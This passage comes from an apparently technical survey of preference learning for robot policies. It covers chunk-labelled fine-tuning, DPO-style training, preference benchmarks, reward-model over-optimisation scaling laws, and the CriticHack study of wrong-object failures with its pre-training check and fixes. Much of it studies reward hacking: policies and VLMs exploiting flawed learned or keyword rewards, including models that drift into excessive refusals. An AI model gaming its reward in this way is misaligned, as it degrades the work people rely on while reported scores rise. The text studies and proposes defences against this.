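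These are the success rates before and after two rounds with chunk labels, in 100 trials each:

| Task | Gemini, before | Gemini, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Inserting a bottle into a carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Passing a plate between hands | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

With Gemini, the researchers also tried a simpler variant that imitated only the highest-scoring 30% of rollouts. It did about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84% on the plate task, probably because successful rollouts were rarer there and more of the useful examples were in failed ones. However, the two variants differ in both the length of the labelled segments and the use of negative examples, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

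The table's results for π0.5 are uncertain, because another passage of *CLIFT* gives 46% for both the bottle and the plate. Either way, π0.5 did much worse than Gemini with the same demonstrations, reward model and number of rollouts, so the starting model can apparently matter as much as the post-training method. Google DeepMind (2026) has since introduced a second version of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which adapts to new robots faster and reaches higher success rates, but only selected testers can use it.

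Gemini's improvement is impressive, but the trials used a small, fixed set of starting arrangements, only five for the plate. The robot practised on the same arrangements between rounds, so the results don't show how well it handles new ones. The trials also didn't compare the human preferences with labels based on success alone, which might have worked almost as well.

The labelling rule can fail to capture preferences about how a task is done. Its 1.8-second window misses delayed consequences, such as a plate that falls because the robot left it too near the edge. About 30% of chunks are labelled positive however badly the robot behaves, so if it swings the knife towards a guest in every rollout, some of those swings will still count as good examples. Because the frame scores partly reflect progress, the labels will favour rushing unless the reward model penalises rough handling strongly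 enough.

### Training on preferences directly

Researchers can also skip the reward model. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy makes a rollout more likely in proportion to $e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. Rearranging this expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} + \text{constant}.$$

For two rollouts with the same start, the constant is the same, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. This leaves

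$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{+}\mid o_t^{+})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{+}\mid o_t^{+})}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{-}\mid o_t^{-})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^{-}\mid o_t^{-})}\right),$$

where $+$ marks the preferred rollout and $-$ the rejected one. Training on this loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and developers first used it for language models. At the start, the two policies are identical and the loss is 0.69. Suppose each rollout has 100 steps and $\beta$ is 0.1. If every action in the preferred rollout becomes 5% more likely and every action in the rejected one 5% less likely, the loss falls to about 0.31. The derivation assumes that the physical world responds predictably to the robot's actions. When it doesn't, a rollout may win by luck, and its actions still become more likely.

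*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss to OpenVLA without collecting human preferences. A VLM splits each task into stages, and a language model writes cost functions for each stage, for example for collisions or path length. The system ranks rollouts by combining these costs with whether the rollout succeeded and how likely the policy was to produce it. It then pairs the best rollouts with the worst, trains on the pairs and repeats the process with new rollouts.

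On 30 real-robot tasks, average success rose from 32.3% to 50.3%. A version that compared individual steps instead of whole rollouts reached 39.3%. Zhang and colleagues also trained separate policies for three objectives, with these results on the real robot:

| Policy | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Trained for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
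| Trained for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Trained for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

Each policy did best on its own objective, and the efficient one collided even more often than the original. Changing the ranking can therefore change how the robot works as well as how often it succeeds. But the balance between safety and speed is fixed during training, so a user who wants a different balance needs another policy. With FPL, the user would change the numbers in the prompt instead.

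*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a related loss that has no reference policy and makes the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones. In its method, PLARE, Gemini sees the first, middle and last frame of two segments and chooses the segment that does the task better. With 10,000 comparisons per task, PLARE's average success rate on four simulated tasks was 70.0%. The average was 61.7% when RL-VLM-F trained a reward model on the same labels, and 78.3% when the policy was trained directly on correct labels. Gemini's labels were wrong 20–30% of the time.

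PLARE also took about a third as long to train, but the comparison slightly favours it because Luu and colleagues tuned one of its settings for each task, and RL-VLM-F was designed for learning from new rollouts. On a real robot, PLARE succeeded more often than RL-VLM-F at picking up a banana and opening a drawer, with ten trials per task. These tests provide little evidence about preferences over style, because the VLM judged only progress on the task.

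They also found that dropping pairs the VLM judged equal improved results on all four tasks, for example from 51.1% to 56.3% on sliding a plate, where 36% of the labels were ties. This gives some support to FPL's decision to drop ties, although a VLM may label a pair a tie because it can't detect the difference, while a person judging hygiene may do so because both rollouts are equally clean.

The same approach works for planners. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score how well a written sub-task matches the scene and the robot's movements. For each situation, they sampled several descriptions and movements, then trained the planning VLM to prefer the description from the highest-scoring match over the one from the lowest. The resulting movements were about as good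 as those from full supervised training. Such a score could help detect a plan that includes the word "gently" when the movements are no gentler, but it doesn't measure whether people like the plan or the movements.

Training without a reward model removes one source of error and leaves fewer settings to tune. It also gives up several useful things:

- Researchers can't inspect a separate model's scores for hygiene or test them on held-out pairs before training the policy.
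- New rollouts arrive without scores, so each round needs new preferences from people or another model. A reward model can score thousands of new rollouts without further labelling.
- The loss requires action probabilities, which flow-matching VLAs don't readily provide and Google's fine-tuning service doesn't expose.
- Every comparison must include the robot's recorded actions. A reward model can also learn from video alone, including videos of people.

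For open-ended preferences, these drawbacks usually outweigh the simplicity of direct training. It is more attractive when there is one fixed objective and plenty of labelled rollouts.

### Do policies follow stated preferences?

The simplest approach would be to tell the robot what one wants. The benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 312 simulated tasks, some with a preference added to the instruction and some without. The 37 preferences are of three kinds: how the arm moves, such as avoiding part of the table; how it performs a skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle; and facts about the user that affect the choice of object. For example, a user who likes to protect table surfaces would want the mug on a coaster.

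The benchmark measures task success separately from preference satisfaction. A program gives each rollout a satisfaction label $d_n$ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and the overall satisfaction over $N$ rollouts is

$$\mathrm{SA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{task } n \text{ succeeded}]\;d_n.$$

A robot that handles the mug correctly but fails to deliver it therefore scores zero.

π0.5 was the best of six VLAs tested without any training on preferences. It completed 97.5% of the tasks with movement preferences and 100% of those with skill preferences, but its satisfaction scores were only 24.4% and 25.0%. These are exactly a quarter of its success rates, which suggests that nearly every successful rollout received the label ¼. If so, the robot didn't follow the preference in one rollout out of four. It simply did the task in its usual way each time. With facts about the user, both success and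 satisfaction were 19.1%.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour raised overall satisfaction to 82.5%. When the same tasks and preferences appeared in new layouts, satisfaction fell to 28.4%, partly because the robot completed just 37.5% of the tasks. Learning preferences could also damage existing skills. A policy that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed 52.3% of tasks without a preference, compared with 91.0% for one that learned both together. However, learning both together reduced satisfaction with movement preferences from 85.4% to 66.1%.

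Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both in 25.0% of attempts. After learning one preference alone and the two together, it never succeeded when instructed to follow only the other. FPL's results with the pegs look much better, but its policy was trained on scores for both speed and peg for every rollout, whereas Li and colleagues taught the preferences as separate instructions. Labelling every rollout on every criterion may make preferences easier to combine, but nobody has tested this on the same tasks.

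When the preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks the user what to do.

All 37 preferences were chosen in advance so that a program could check them, and all tests were in simulation. Li and colleagues did not test FPL or CLIFT, but their tasks would suit a comparison. Researchers could score the same rollouts on movement preferences, train one policy with scores in its prompt and another with ordinary written preferences, and compare the two in new layouts.

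## How optimising a learned reward goes wrong

Policy gradients, reward conditioning and direct preference training all make a policy produce more of the behaviour that was preferred or scored highly. If a reward model overrates some behaviour, training on its scores will produce more of that too. An accuracy test can miss this problem because it uses rollouts that already exist. Suppose a reward model is right about 990 of 1,000 recorded rollouts, making it 99% accurate, but gives its highest scores to the other ten, in which the robot swings a knife past a guest to save time. A policy that learns to get the highest score will swing the knife every time, and the model will then be wrong about all of that policy's rollouts.

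### Quality that rises and then falls

Language-model developers had often seen this effect before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

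The gold score followed a simple formula for each method. If $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ is the distance from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling gives the best answers at $d = 2$, and all of the improvement is gone by $d = 4$.

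Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, in that it kept the policy closer to the start without improving the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That threshold evidently doesn't apply to every task and model, since FPL's toast policy improved with about 1,477 judgements.

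Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for high scores then also selects for quality, and each extra point of score brings an average of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, this is 0.75. The policy improves less than its score suggests, but it does improve. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by being concentrated among the highest scores. A reward model whose hygiene scores are slightly noisy is therefore less dangerous than one that gives a high score whenever the gripper hides the crumbs from the camera.

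Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the value of $K$ at which the gain stops growing, but would raise the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results well, although plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used no human judges.

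The same problem occurs when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

### Why low error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. A policy's regret is how far its true return falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the situations and actions it produces make up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the training distribution. Then some reward model has an average error of at most $\epsilon$, as a fraction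 of the reward's range, and yet makes this policy optimal.

We can easily construct such a reward model by assigning the maximum reward to the situations and actions of the bad policy and the correct reward everywhere else. The errors may be as large as possible, but they affect so little of the data that the average error stays below $\epsilon$. The knife example has this form, with all the errors in 1% of the recordings.

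In principle, if the data covers every combination of situation and action, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. How small depends on how often the rarest combination appears in the data. With a million equally common combinations and a permitted regret of 0.1, the bound given by Fluri and colleagues requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, even in the most favourable case. A robot's cameras can produce far more than a million different images, so the error would have to be smaller still.

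A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Researchers have proved that, for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, a reward model can predict preferences accurately on the starting policy's own answers and still lead to a bad policy after training with the penalty. This can happen if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy gives very rarely, because the reward model can overrate that answer by enough to outweigh the penalty.

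These worst-case results prove that a misleading reward model exists, not that training is likely to produce it, and Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case. For a robot, it is still useful to check which harmful behaviours are rare in the recordings, because a good average accuracy is almost no evidence that the reward model scores those behaviours correctly.

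### Which behaviours become more common

The standard objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution that shows which behaviours training will favour. For whole rollouts, the objective is

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) - \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}.$$

Because $r(\tau) = \beta\log e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into

$$-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}.$$

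The denominator isn't a probability distribution, since its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_\tau \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, gives the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. It multiplies each rollout's starting probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

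Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the one above, which is a wrong-object failure. In most other failures it opens nothing. With $\beta = 0.25$, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score $r$ | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.64 | 12.9 | 2.59 | 45% |
| Wrong-object failure | 15% | 0.61 | 11.5 | 1.72 | 30% |
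| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 25% |

The average score rises from 0.35 to 0.52 and success more than doubles, but wrong-object failures also roughly double. These failures increase even though the reward model correctly ranks them below successes, because both outcomes replace low-scoring attempts in which no drawer opens.

When every outcome has a single score, lowering $\beta$ makes an outcome more common as long as its score is above the policy's current average. In the example, the average starts at 0.35, so wrong-object failures, which score 0.61, become more common at first. The average passes 0.61 when $\beta$ is about 0.12, and these failures become rarer as $\beta$ falls further.

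Small changes to the scores can reverse the result. The next table compares the first example with one where successes score 0.63 and wrong-object failures 0.70, and everything else is the same:

| $\beta$ | Success (0.64) | Wrong object (0.61) | Success (0.63) | Wrong object (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 30% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.10 | 63% | 35% | 39% | 59% |
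| 0.05 | 71% | 29% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 14% | 4% | 96% |

In the second case, success rises to about 42% near $\beta = 0.15$ and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising to 0.70. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall. Anyone who stopped at $\beta = 0.25$ would see success nearly double and might conclude that the reward model was sound. In both cases, the scores for success and wrong-object failure are averages from a drawer task in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments with trained policies produced both patterns.

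Real scores vary within each outcome, and as $\beta$ falls, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose every success scores 0.64, while half of the wrong-object failures score 0.80 and the other half 0.42. The failures still average 0.61, less than the successes, but with $\beta = 0.05$ success falls to 10% and wrong-object failures reach 90%.

The harm can be even harder to notice when the preferences are about how a robot does a task. If the second outcome were a finished table with a dropped plate, a test of task completion would count it as a success, so the measured success rate in the first example would rise from 35% to 75%.

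The formula also shows when a very rare behaviour can become dominant. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as Robometer's do, optimisation can make a rollout at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. That is 55 times for $\beta = 0.25$, but 485 million times for $\beta = 0.05$. FPL's raw scores have no upper limit, so there is no such limit on how much more likely a rollout can become.

All of this assumes that the policy can produce any mixture of rollouts. A real robot's policy can't, because chance also affects what happens. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which outcomes will become more common than for predicting their exact shares.

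### Evidence from multimodal models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested deliberately imperfect rewards on VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. During training, the smallest model's reward rose while the quality of its answers fell by an average of 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. A much larger VLM judged the answers and classed 42.6% of them as exploiting the reward. The figure was 18.3% for the largest model, but 54.9% of that model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

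A better reward also compared answers with reference answers by looking for keywords. The largest model exploited this reward in 11.9% of cases. With it, the model improved by 0.22 points on average, but 26.4% of its answers got worse.

Yao and colleagues then added points for citing visual evidence, which they again checked by keywords. Exploitation increased at every model size, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest, because a model could mention the right objects without using the image properly. On questions about charts, where a VLM checked the evidence instead, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra information helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the two comparisons used different tasks as well as different checks, and the changes are small.

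These rewards were automated and had known weaknesses, so the results don't show how often a reward model trained on human preferences would fail. These results are most relevant to planners that write text. If such a planner is rewarded for mentioning the spatula, it could earn the reward just as easily with a plan that never uses the spatula.

Robot training can fail in the same way even when nobody made the reward flawed on purpose. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues asked an untuned VLM whether a simulated robot had completed its task, and used the yes-or-no answer as the reward. On a nut-assembly task, the VLM often answered yes while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

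Demo2Reward tries to fix this by changing only the instruction given to the VLM that judges success. A second VLM sees a few demonstrations and examples of the first VLM's mistakes, then proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new instruction if it reduces the errors, with false reports of success counting a hundred times as much as missed successes. On a task that involved moving a can, the rate of false successes fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes correctly recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

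This is usually a good trade early in training. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the original rates apply to whole attempts. It would receive a reward in about 30% of attempts, and only one in six of these would be a real success. With the new wording, it would receive fewer rewards, but only for real successes.

The error rates were measured on the same demonstrations that the system used to choose the wording, so they are probably lower than they would be on new ones. But the policies also improved, both in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The tests measured task completion, so they don't show whether rewording would help with criteria such as hygiene. Some of the best instructions were factually wrong, such as one that called a blue stick red, so a phrase that makes sense to a person doesn't always give the most accurate scores.

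### Where errors enter with open-set preferences

Open-set preferences let a reward cover more of what people care about, but errors can enter in at least six ways. Experiments at least partly support some of these, while others are inferences from how the methods work.

**The reward doesn't depend on criteria that no annotator mentions**, so training may sacrifice them to raise another score. Two experiments give this some support. When Torne and colleagues trained table-setting policies on success alone, the robot learned to put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates. GRAPE's policy for efficiency collided slightly more often than the policy it started from. The researchers chose the objective in both cases, so we can only infer that the same happens when annotators name the criteria.

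A reward model can score a robot on a criterion missing from its training data, even if it hasn't learned to recognise that criterion. For example, a user can ask for a score on "keeping crumbs off the table", but the number may mostly reflect how well the food is plated. Training on that score would then improve the plating and leave the crumbs. This is an inference, as no published robot study seems to have trained a policy on a criterion that the reward model's data lacked. Chatbot reward models have shown encouraging results on new criteria, but those results measured accuracy on existing answers, not what happens when a policy optimises the score.

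**Rewards can depend on wording.** In experiments, paraphrasing a task instruction can change a VLM's score for the same video. Demo2Reward shows that the wording can also affect the policy. The names of criteria may cause the same problem, though this is an inference.

When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a policy can offset a real loss on one criterion with a false gain on another. With equal weights, the reward model can cancel a real two-point loss in hygiene by overrating smoothness by two points. Yao and colleagues' experiment with an added evidence term supports the general idea, as do language-model results in which training concentrated on the easiest objective. This is still an inference for robots, because FPL's comparison with a combined score also changed the training method.

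**Very high target scores.** A reward-conditioned policy has no $\beta$, but asking it for a very high score can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot sometimes places toast carefully on a plate and sometimes throws it. Careful placements always score 1. One throw in ten lands perfectly and scores 3, and the rest score −2, so throws average −1.5. A policy asked for a score of 3 will imitate the throws, because only throws reached that score. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes earlier findings that very high targets can make a policy "count on luck" in this way.

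Results differ on how harmful such targets are. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the best target was 0.8 times the highest recorded return for one set of simulated walking data and equal to it for two others. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, targets above any return in the data generally worked better. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that an out-of-range target still raised a four-legged robot's reward, but many more attempts ended early when the returns had not been rescaled. These studies used ordinary rewards. With a learned reward, a high target also risks selecting rollouts that the reward model scores too highly, though this is an inference.

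If the reward model stays fixed while the policy improves, the policy's rollouts become less like those that people compared, and the reward model's accuracy on the original data becomes less relevant. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) showed in simulated tasks that a learned reward can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. FPL reduces this risk by retraining the reward model on new preferences in every round, whereas CLIFT kept the same one throughout. CLIFT's success rates still rose, but they would not reveal a gradual loss of smoothness or care.

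## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

Before trusting a learned reward, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures and that the policy succeeds more often after training. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on rewards that passed both checks, but the policies still became more likely to act on the wrong object. The paper also presents a way to predict this problem before training and a fix that works in simulation.

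### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

In the simulated drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The outcome depends on the drawer positions recorded by the simulator, so the reward model has no influence on it.

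The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues used PPO to train some copies of it on Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the rollout, and others on the score from RoboReward's larger model. As a control, they trained a third group on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and they tested every resulting policy on the same 512 random seeds.

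The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every run with either reward model. They also rose slightly with the completion reward, but that increase could be due to chance. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the rewards must have caused the difference.

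The effect also appeared when the researchers ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, which could be due to chance, and to 20.0% with completion.

Over-optimisation was easier to notice when training was restricted to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy. In one such run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so monitoring the success rate would have revealed the problem.

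These were all diffusion policies trained for a single task, not VLMs or VLAs, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a large pretrained model. But Liang and colleagues found RoboReward rewarding the wrong object when they were working with a VLA, π0.

### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that made little progress, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the first group and just 0.539 against the second. The overall figure is their weighted average:

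$$\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914+\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539=0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues then scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer could evidently detect that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the right one. RoboReward had the same weakness.

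Accuracy on a named criterion such as hygiene can mislead in the same way if most test pairs compare a success with a failure.

### A check before training

The reweighting formula from the previous section says that mild optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace. Luo and colleagues turned this into a check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
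2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward intended for training.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average of the rollouts they compete with. If the wrong-object average is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so the comparison is with all rollouts.

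In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy in place of the target. Wrong-object stacks should therefore be compared only with successful stacks. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of two positions. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase with a near-red decoy in that position, and they rose from 20% to 69%. After the researchers swapped the two cubes, training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero. These stacks also fell to zero when the target stayed in the first position but training used both near-red and blue decoys. The researchers had predicted this too, because Robometer could distinguish blue from red and the target's position now scored higher on average.

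These are some of the results:

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing rollouts | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

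The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which the researchers retrained the full policy, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The check used 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. On a real robot, people can supply the labels by watching the videos. Robometer's scores for the starting policy's real trials averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

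This check misses failures that the starting policy never produces or that nobody thinks to label. It is also exact only for mild optimisation. Stronger optimisation favours the highest-scoring rollouts, so those are worth watching too. In a study with a different starting policy, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

### Extending the check to hygiene

Luo and colleagues tested the check only on wrong-object failures. It could also work for a named criterion, though this is untested. For the toast task, people would label each of the starting policy's rollouts as a clean delivery, a delivery in which the gripper touched the toast, or a failed delivery. They would then compare average scores as before. The score should be the full reward used in training, because a high score for speed could outweigh a low one for hygiene.

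Suppose the results are as follows:

| Outcome | Share of rollouts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | 20% | 0.8 |
| Delivery with touched toast | 30% | 0.6 |
| Failed delivery | 50% | 0.1 |

The overall average is 0.39, so training would at first produce more touched toast, even though the reward model correctly prefers clean deliveries. If the robot rarely failed, most of its other attempts would be clean deliveries, which score higher, so training would reduce touched toast. A reward model that is safe for a skilled policy could therefore be harmful for one that often fails.

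Torne and colleagues train their policy by imitation, with scores in its prompt, so the average matters less. A closer equivalent would be to find the recorded rollouts with scores near those the user plans to request, and count those in which the toast is touched.

Rare outcomes need more rollouts. With ten examples of touched toast whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on the average score is about 0.19, nearly as large as the gap of 0.21 in this example.

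### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts trouble, the reward has to change. Robometer rewarded the wrong-object failures because an object had moved as if the robot were doing the task. Luo and colleagues removed this evidence from the images:

1. After each rollout, they restored the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames that Robometer would receive.
2. They moved every object not named in the instruction back to its first position, leaving the robot and the named object where they were.
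3. They rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer with the original instruction.

In the altered frames of a wrong-object failure, the robot appears to pull at nothing. In the drawer task, the average score of these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, similar to the results of training on the simulator's measure of completion. In the stacking arrangement where the problem had been worst, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The problem returned when the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back.

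The method needs a simulator because a real camera can't show what the scene would have looked like if the upper drawer had stayed in place. But a policy trained this way can run on a real robot. On the Franka arm, 10.8% of the policy's trials were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, and success rates were about the same.

This fix could be counterproductive when the preferences are about how carefully the robot acts. If the robot knocks over a glass while putting down a plate, the altered frames will show the glass still standing. A separate score based on the original video would have to penalise the accident.

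Another option is to train a classifier on labelled outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 rollouts that the simulator had labelled, some of them from policies already trained on earlier rewards. They then used it to train the second drawer policy. Robometer had raised that policy's success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8. The classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not measurably help. If people have to label several hundred outcomes anyway, a simple classifier may be a better reward than a large pretrained model, at least for recognising success.

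### KL limits and early stopping

Keeping the policy close to its starting point would only have slowed the problem in the drawer task. A quarter of the way through training the second policy on Robometer, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. By the end, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have limited these failures but given up most of the gain in success. Policies trained on Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's output had a slightly larger KL divergence from the starting policy but no increase in wrong-object failures, so the reward used in training mattered more than how far the policy moved.

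A KL limit is still a simple safeguard against behaviour that is missing from the reward model's training data, and early stopping helps when quality rises and then falls. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping a chatbot's training when a detector found signs of reward hacking led to answers that GPT-4 judged better than those produced with a KL penalty.

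*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping training when a separate evaluation starts to decline. In its tests, this rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy training runs early, but the training curves were synthetic. In the main drawer experiment, an evaluation that measured only success would never have triggered the rule, because success kept rising. Developers would need to track wrong-object failures separately or, for open-ended preferences, each criterion that people care about. Tracking more criteria would cause more false alarms. With ten independent criteria and a 1.5% false alarm rate for each, about 14% of healthy runs would stop early.

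Optimisation can also continue after training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that generating several outputs and using the one with the highest score exploits the same errors in the reward model. A planner whose training was stopped early is still at risk of over-optimisation if it generates fifty plans and uses the one the reward model scores highest.

### Combining several reward models

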